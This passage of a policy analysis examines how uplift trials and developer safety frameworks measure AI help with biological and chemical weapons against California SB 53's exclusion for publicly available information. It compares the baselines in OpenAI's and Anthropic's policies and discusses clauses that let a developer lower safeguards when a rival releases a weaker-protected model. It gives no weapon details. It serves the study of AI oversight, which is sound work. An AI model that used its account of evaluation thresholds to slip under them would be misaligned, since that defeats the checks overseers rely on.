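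Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. Their software recorded every use of the models it hosted, but they could not rule out that people used a chatbot elsewhere. They argue that most people taking the written tests worked in person for an hourly wage and had little reason to cheat. Any cheating would probably have raised the scores of the internet-only group, so the true uplift could be larger than they measured.

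The right control group for SB 53's exclusion is one that uses the internet without AI, because the statute does not count foundation models as public sources. If the control group reads AI summaries, the baseline includes help from those models, and the trial would understate the help that the law is meant to count. SB 1047's final text would have allowed a different control group, with access to AI models below the bill's thresholds, but none of these trials used one.

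A control group without AI is also becoming less realistic. In 2023, beginners ordinarily used a search engine. By 2026, many people ask a chatbot first, so a trial that takes it away may be testing them on a skill they have stopped practising. Their searches could be worse than those of similar people in 2023, which would make the measured uplift too high. Contamination, where people in the control group use AI anyway, makes the estimate too low, and it is hard to tell from a trial which error is bigger.

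Firewalls also do not block ordinary web pages that a chatbot wrote. Organisers could restrict the internet-only group to pages from before chatbots became common, but that would remove several years of real research and make the public baseline too weak.

### What a trial can and cannot show about the exclusion

In April 2026, biosecurity experts told the New York Times that several chatbots had given them detailed answers about turning pathogens into weapons. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that replied that such answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. A literature search could test whether the information was publicly available. A trial could help test whether the answers enabled harm, but it would measure what people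 achieve, while the exclusion depends on whether the information is accessible elsewhere.

A trial that finds no uplift does not prove that the information was public. The groups may have performed similarly because everything the model said was easy to find. But the model's advice may also have been wrong, participants may have been unable to carry it out, or the trial may have had too few participants to detect a difference. There is evidence for each of these last three explanations in the laboratory trial. A model could give beginners a correct, unpublished answer, and the trial would still find no uplift if they lacked the skill to use it.

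Large uplift does not rule out the exclusion for publicly available information. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that typing a question and getting the information already assembled is starkly different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. But both people may be looking for the same published facts. If a model raises the success rate from 5 to 17 percent only by finding the right paper quickly and restating it, the uplift is real, but the exclusion in SB 53 may still apply.

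In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found the questions of two of the tests posted in full online. The researchers ended data collection early for one test and asked people not to look at the answers for the other. This was sensible for a trial, since copying an answer doesn't demonstrate ability. But an answer that anyone can find online counts as public under the exclusion, so the researchers had to keep participants away from some public information to get a useful measurement.

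A trial could come closer to the legal question by adding a third group, which gets the web and the best public source on the subject. The total uplift then divides into two parts:

uplift = [P(success with the source) − P(success with the web alone)] + [P(success with the model) − P(success with the source)]

The uplift from a model can be divided into the value of having the right document and the value the model adds to it. Suppose 10 percent of participants succeed with the web alone, 25 percent with the web and the document, and 30 percent with the web and the model. Of the 20 percentage points of uplift, 15 come from finding the document and 5 from the model's explanations or adaptations. A developer relying on SB 53 would argue that only the 5 points count. Critics of the exclusion would count all 20, because the attacker would not otherwise have had the document.

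In the test where everyone received the paper, the model added nothing measurable, which hints at how such a trial might turn out. But someone would have to choose the document, and the two sides would argue about the choice. If no single document came close to the model's answer, the third group would have nothing to read, and the organisers' failure to find one would be evidence that the exclusion does not apply.

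Even this design would not settle whether the source is in a "substantially similar form". In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any one model. A video may teach a technique better than a chatbot's written instructions and still have a very different form. A court that compared only people's performance would treat the two as equivalent, but the statute also requires it to compare the information.

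The choice of participants creates another mismatch. The internet-only groups of 2026 were mainly novices, which would have suited SB 1047's "ordinary person". If ordinary people with hours to search answered only 5 percent of questions correctly, a regulator could have argued that the answers were not reasonably accessible to them, although some of the questions tested reasoning as well as searching. SB 53 leaves out the ordinary person, so a developer could reply that a specialist would have found the answers. An internet-only group of experts, like the one OpenAI used in 2024, would then be better evidence.

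Trials are more useful for other parts of the definition. A large uplift is evidence that a model would "materially contribute" to a disaster, and a well-run trial that finds no uplift is evidence against it. The State's lawyers would ask how large an effect the trial could have detected, and a developer that relied on the main laboratory result would have to explain the 36 percent figure.

Gupta and colleagues' trial also shows that a model can give "expert-level assistance" without confirmed uplift. Reviewers compared the model's instructions with those of a teacher with a doctorate. For the three kinds of weapon without confirmed uplift, they rated between 19 and 69 percent of the conversations as expert-level or better. A developer therefore could not use a null result to argue that its model never gives expert-level help. Expert-level help also does not prove uplift, since it may add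 little to what a determined searcher could put together.

A trial can find no average effect even if a few participants benefit greatly, as RAND's added team suggests. Those few matter because one capable attacker could be enough to cause the kind of disaster that SB 53 covers. Researchers could report the best participants' results separately, but a trial with 75 people in each group would have only a few of them.

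Trial records may help a court more than trial scores. Hong and colleagues stored the participants' conversations with the models and their search histories, and Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the conversations to judge whether the advice was correct. A specialist could use the same records to check how much of the advice had already been published. OpenAI did something similar in 2024, when it examined its participants' searches and found that published information was easier to locate than it had expected. Such a review would cost far less than a new trial, and it would compare the model's answers with public sources, as the exclusion requires.

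## What developers compare their models with

Developers must choose a baseline long before any trial or lawsuit, because their safety frameworks set out in advance which capabilities call for stronger protection. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Both companies refer to a past year in these thresholds instead of using SB 53's comparison.

### OpenAI's 2021 baseline

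OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 15, 2025) is the company's policy on severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

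A 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so it is close to a world of books, papers and search engines. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 existed, but they were far weaker. The words "unlimited access" strengthen the baseline further, because they suggest a novice who can get past every paywall and search without a time limit. SB 1047's baseline included only information reasonably accessible to an ordinary person.

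OpenAI's threshold depends on what the novice can do, whereas SB 53's exclusion depends on what information is publicly available. If a model explains an obscure report from before 2021 to a novice who could not have found or understood it alone, that help can count toward OpenAI's threshold even if SB 53's exclusion applies.

OpenAI also uses 2021 when it decides which kinds of danger to track. One of its five criteria is that the danger must be "net new", meaning that people could not currently cause the harm at that scale, with that kind of attacker or at that cost, using existing tools without frontier AI. The criterion resembles the exclusion in that OpenAI does not track a danger that fails it. But it applies to a whole class of outcomes, and it takes account of cost and skill, as the Senate versions of SB 1047 did. If only a specialist with $1 million could do something without AI,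 and a model lets a student do it for $10,000, the danger is net new even if every fact involved is already public.

2021 is only an example for this criterion, so OpenAI could choose a later date without changing the text, but it could not do so for the High threshold.

The 2025 version also began tracking nuclear and radiological weapons less closely than biological and chemical ones. OpenAI reasoned that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but that the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified and the physical barriers are high. The public information therefore worried the company less than the classified information, which it said it could not fully study. SB 53 would make much the same distinction, because its exclusion can cover a textbook account but not a classified detail that a model worked out.

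### How OpenAI applies the threshold

OpenAI runs automated tests with warning scores set in advance, and adds expert reviews or laboratory studies when its internal Safety Advisory Group asks for them. It does not compare every release with 2021 tools.

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model, to approved organisations. It has the same weights as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer questions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). On a test of knowledge about biological risks, it refused 9.4 percent of the questions and answered 78.3 percent correctly, while Astra refused 29.2 percent and answered 63.3 percent correctly. OpenAI then counted each refusal as a correct answer to estimate how much knowledge safety training might be hiding. That raised the score to 85.0 percent,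 above the 80 percent that the company treats as a sign of High capability.

A test score of this kind does not measure what a person with 2021 tools would have achieved. Someone has to make that comparison beforehand, when choosing 80 percent as the threshold, so the threshold is only as reliable as that person's judgement.

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, so it tests for what the model could output if someone got past its refusals. This makes its test stricter than SB 53 in one respect. The law's exclusion concerns information that a model "outputs", and a model that refuses to answer outputs nothing useful.

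On the same day, OpenAI corrected Astra's score on a biology test run by SecureBio from 61.6 to 59.2 percent. The original score was slightly higher because Astra could search the web during the test, while the models it was compared with could not.

### Whether the 2021 wording still stands

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Free Press Journal reported that much of the document dated back to 2023 and that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds (*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

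OpenAI is not known to have published a rewritten version since. On September 1, when OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, its *Path to Astra* still linked to its page about the 2025 version. In that version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. At the end of October, the company still rated GPT-Rosalind-6 as High in biology and chemistry. The April 2025 wording therefore appears to be current, though the rewrite could still change the baseline.

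OpenAI does not always repeat the 2021 date when it applies the threshold. *ChatGPT agent*, its safety document for a product that carries out tasks on a computer, describes High capability as meaningfully helping a novice to create severe biological harm, and that description does not mention 2021. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could do this, but treated it as High to be cautious. Someone who read only that document could not tell whether the novice's alternative was the web as it was in 2021 or as it was when the document was published.

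### A fixed date and a moving one

SB 53 does not set a date for its comparison, so its baseline changes as people publish and delete information. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, so the same information can be included in one baseline but not the other.

If a model in 2026 closely repeats a finding that a journal published in 2024, SB 53's exclusion probably applies because the finding is public. Under OpenAI's threshold, the finding counts as the model's contribution because it was not available in 2021. The results reverse if a manual was on a website in 2021 but the owner deleted every copy in 2025. SB 53 counts a model's reproduction of the manual because the information is no longer accessible, while OpenAI's baseline includes the manual. A fixed date is usually stricter for developers because people publish far more than they withdraw.

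Some invented numbers show how much the date can matter. Suppose that 24 of 100 novices complete a task when they have the web and a new model:

| What the novices have without the new model | Successes per 100 | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The tools of 2021 | 10 | 14 points |
| Today's web, without AI | 16 | 8 points |
| Today's web, with the AI models already available | 22 | 2 points |

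SB 53's choice of sources is closest to the middle row, although the law compares information rather than success. OpenAI's threshold uses the top row. The 14 points in that row include 6 that come from the better videos and additional papers published since 2021 rather than from AI. A fixed baseline therefore overstates what the model adds, by more each year.

In return, OpenAI keeps earlier chatbots out of its baseline, along with any web pages they have written. This avoids the problem of copied chatbot answers, which SB 53 leaves unsettled. OpenAI can also apply the same standard to a model in 2025 and another in 2028, so any change in the result has to come from the model.

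The main difficulty is that researchers cannot fully recreate the test conditions of 2021. They could use web archives to limit participants to pages published by then, but they could not restore that year's search engine or its users' habits. The internet-only groups in the recent trials are a reasonable substitute, though they are closer to the middle row than to the top one.

A fixed threshold also becomes less informative once every new model exceeds it. If a company's ordinary models all far surpass the tools of 2021, the label High no longer separates the more dangerous ones from the rest. OpenAI's next level, Critical, covers a different kind of capability. A model reaches it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or by making a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. If a new model helped twice as many novices succeed as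 an earlier High model, that alone would not make it Critical.

### What Anthropic means by "otherwise"

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as version 3.0 in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. Version 3.4, effective July 8, has separate thresholds for existing and new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for existing weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. This implies a comparison, but Anthropic does not specify what to compare the model with. A cautious assessor could compare it with a library alone, while a lenient one could also include last year's chatbots.

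The threshold for new weapons has a more definite baseline. It covers a model that lets a well-resourced team do what would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. One footnote in the policy gives a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means, and another gives "hundreds" as an example of a small number of specialists.

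The statutory exclusion also depends on the word "otherwise," which none of the three state laws explains. Anthropic's footnote settles much of the question in a few words, but the policy gives the year only as an example, so someone could argue for a different one.

Anthropic's example also includes some AI models in the baseline, unlike SB 53. If a model released today gave a team the same help as the best model of 2023, it would add nothing by Anthropic's measure. Under SB 53, an answer that only a 2023 chatbot could give is not public, so the exclusion would not cover it. The difference is probably small in practice, since the models of 2023 were weak by 2026 standards. But developers can include older AI models in a baseline without the baseline rising over time, provided that the cutoff date stays fixed.

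The comparison with specialists also doesn't depend on what has been published. A team that has all the relevant papers may still need someone who knows which of them to believe. A model that can take that person's place crosses the threshold, even if none of the facts it supplies are new. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer could at least try to match the model's answers with published documents one by one.

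### The frameworks under SB 53

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. OpenAI wrote a separate one, the undated *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover both SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It has three tiers of CBRN risk.

A model is in Tier 1 if it offers "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", or if it gives minor uplift or lowers barriers for experts. Tier 2 uses the Preparedness Framework's 2021 baseline, and Tier 3 is close to that framework's Critical level.

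Tier 1 sets no date for its comparison, which matters because search engines now show AI-written summaries. In the invented example above, the model adds only 2 points to what people can do with today's web and AI, which seems to fit Tier 1, but 14 points to what they could do with the tools of 2021, which seems to fit Tier 2. The sensible reading is that the higher tier applies, since fitting Tier 1 doesn't stop a model from meeting the Tier 2 description. But the framework doesn't include this rule, so a developer could cite the Tier 1 wording to argue for the lower tier.

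The framework's examples are more lenient than SB 53 in one respect and stricter in another. Its Tier 1 examples include a model that combines public information within a single field and one that gives step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. SB 53 probably counts a procedure that a model assembles from scattered papers, unless someone has published a similar one, but OpenAI's lowest tier could include the same procedure.

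OpenAI's Tier 2 examples include accurate, detailed information that would be "difficult for a non-specialist to obtain via open internet or manuals". This is close to SB 1047's ordinary-person test, which SB 53's drafters left out. Because OpenAI has to follow its published framework, it may have bound itself to a comparison that SB 53 does not require.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not contain the exclusion, and it does not define the statute's term "publicly accessible" or OpenAI's own term "publicly available information". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy also does not contain the exclusion or define either term.

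This matters little for Anthropic, whose policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense, for dangers such as existential threats. According to a footnote, the company deals with statutory definitions like SB 53's in separate compliance frameworks. If Anthropic relies on the exclusion, it would do so in those frameworks.

OpenAI's omission of the exclusion is more informative, because its document is the framework that SB 53 requires. The omission does not prove that the company gives up the exclusion, since the framework covers catastrophic risks "as defined under" the act, and that definition contains the exclusion. The framework also covers the EU's category of systemic risk, which has no equivalent exclusion, so a danger from public information could still fall within the framework. A company lawyer might reply that the EU's definition covers only risks specific to the most capable models,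 and that the risk from repeating a textbook is not one of them.

The exclusion could also affect OpenAI's incident reports in ways the framework would not show. The company's internal plan for safety incidents uses its own broad definitions. Staff first investigate an incident and then analyse whether it meets the legal criteria for reporting it to the authorities. If a model gave someone public information about a weapon, staff would probably investigate, and the exclusion would matter only in the legal analysis, which outsiders do not see.

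The baselines compare as follows:

| Text | What the model is compared with | Date of the comparison | AI models in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's exclusion | Information public in a substantially similar form | None given | No foundation models |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, High level | Unlimited access to a baseline of tools | 2021 | Only the weak ones of 2021, if any |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, Tier 1 | Public information or search engines | None given | Unclear, since search engines now include AI summaries |
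| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, Tier 2 | Unlimited access to a baseline of tools | 2021 | Only the weak ones of 2021, if any |
| Anthropic, existing weapons | Not specified | None given | Not specified |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A team that has to recruit a leading specialist | 2023, as an example | The best models of 2023 |

### When a rival releases a similar model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers the case where a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Such a release could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's safeguards would make less difference. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires, on three conditions. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective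 than the rival's, with evidence to support that claim.

Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 50. If the only condition were that OpenAI's filters stop more than the rival's, OpenAI could lower its figure to 51. A third company with the same policy could then do the same, and the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for all of them.

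The condition about overall risk therefore matters most, and it is hard to meet. Lowering the figure from 95 to 51 leaves the total risk unchanged only if attackers could do just as well with the rival's model alone, which Williams and colleagues doubted. OpenAI would also have to learn enough about a competitor's safeguards to confirm how weak they were.

Rivals' models can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this procedure. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments". The framework does not require a public acknowledgement when the group does this in an ordinary decision. It is unclear how much weight the group can give this risk before the three conditions apply.

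OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no clause on rivals' releases. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds enough protection. If the company lowered its safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, a regulator could argue that it had broken the Frontier Governance Framework, which the law obliges it to follow. OpenAI could answer that its risk assessments are allowed to draw on market analyses and experience with other deployed models, and so can take competitors into account.

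Anthropic's rules about competitors, by contrast, mostly call for more caution. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection. Anthropic defines "highly capable" by a model's ability to automate AI research, so these commitments do not depend on a model's usefulness for weapons.

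For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic commits to keep at least its current protections regardless of what competitors do, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. These protections include filters on the model's conversations, controls on who may use it with fewer restrictions, and security for its weights.

Anthropic can still argue that its models add little risk to what other AI systems already pose. The policy calls this a marginal risk analysis, although the term usually also covers comparisons with libraries and search engines. When the company uses this argument to go ahead despite high industry-wide risk, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the independent trust that helps choose the company's directors must both approve the report. The policy also commits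 Anthropic to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own marginal contribution is small.

The public-information exclusion takes a risk out of the law's definition, so the developer need not assess or disclose it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses about rivals leave the risk in the assessment and affect what the company does about it. They also require the company to tell the public when it relies on a rival's model, whereas a developer can rely on the exclusion without telling anyone.

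The two kinds of rule also differ on whether a developer can point to another AI model. If a rival gives away a model that answers the same dangerous questions, OpenAI may be able to weaken its filters under its own policy. It could not use the rival's answers to claim SB 53's exclusion, because a foundation model is not a permitted source. OpenAI would still have to cover the full weapon risk in its published assessment, even while explaining why it had weakened its protections against that risk.
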